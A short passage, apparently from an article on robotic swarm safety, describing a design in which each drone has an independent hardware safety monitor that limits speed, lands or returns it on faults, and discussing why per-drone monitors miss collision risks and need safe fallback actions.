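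Giacomossi and colleagues therefore treat the swarm program as untrusted, rather than relying on predictions of what it will do, and give each drone a separate safety monitor that runs on its own hardware. The monitor limits the drone's speed if a motor or battery develops a fault, lands it if satellite positioning becomes too poor, and sends it back to base if it loses radio contact. The monitor has to meet a much stricter standard than the swarm program, and the team calculates that it must catch more than 99.91 per cent of the faults that are critical to flight. Nobody has yet built or flown the design.

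These three rules concern the condition of a single drone, so a hundred healthy drones could fly dangerously close together without breaking a rule. The in-flight check in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* addresses this danger by comparing where different drones could go.

A monitor also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. A drone in open air can usually hover or land. But a cloakroom robot that stops in front of the fire exit blocks it, and every robot that stops outside the delivery area counts towards the 10 per cent limit. Engineers would still have to predict what the swarm does when several monitors intervene at once.
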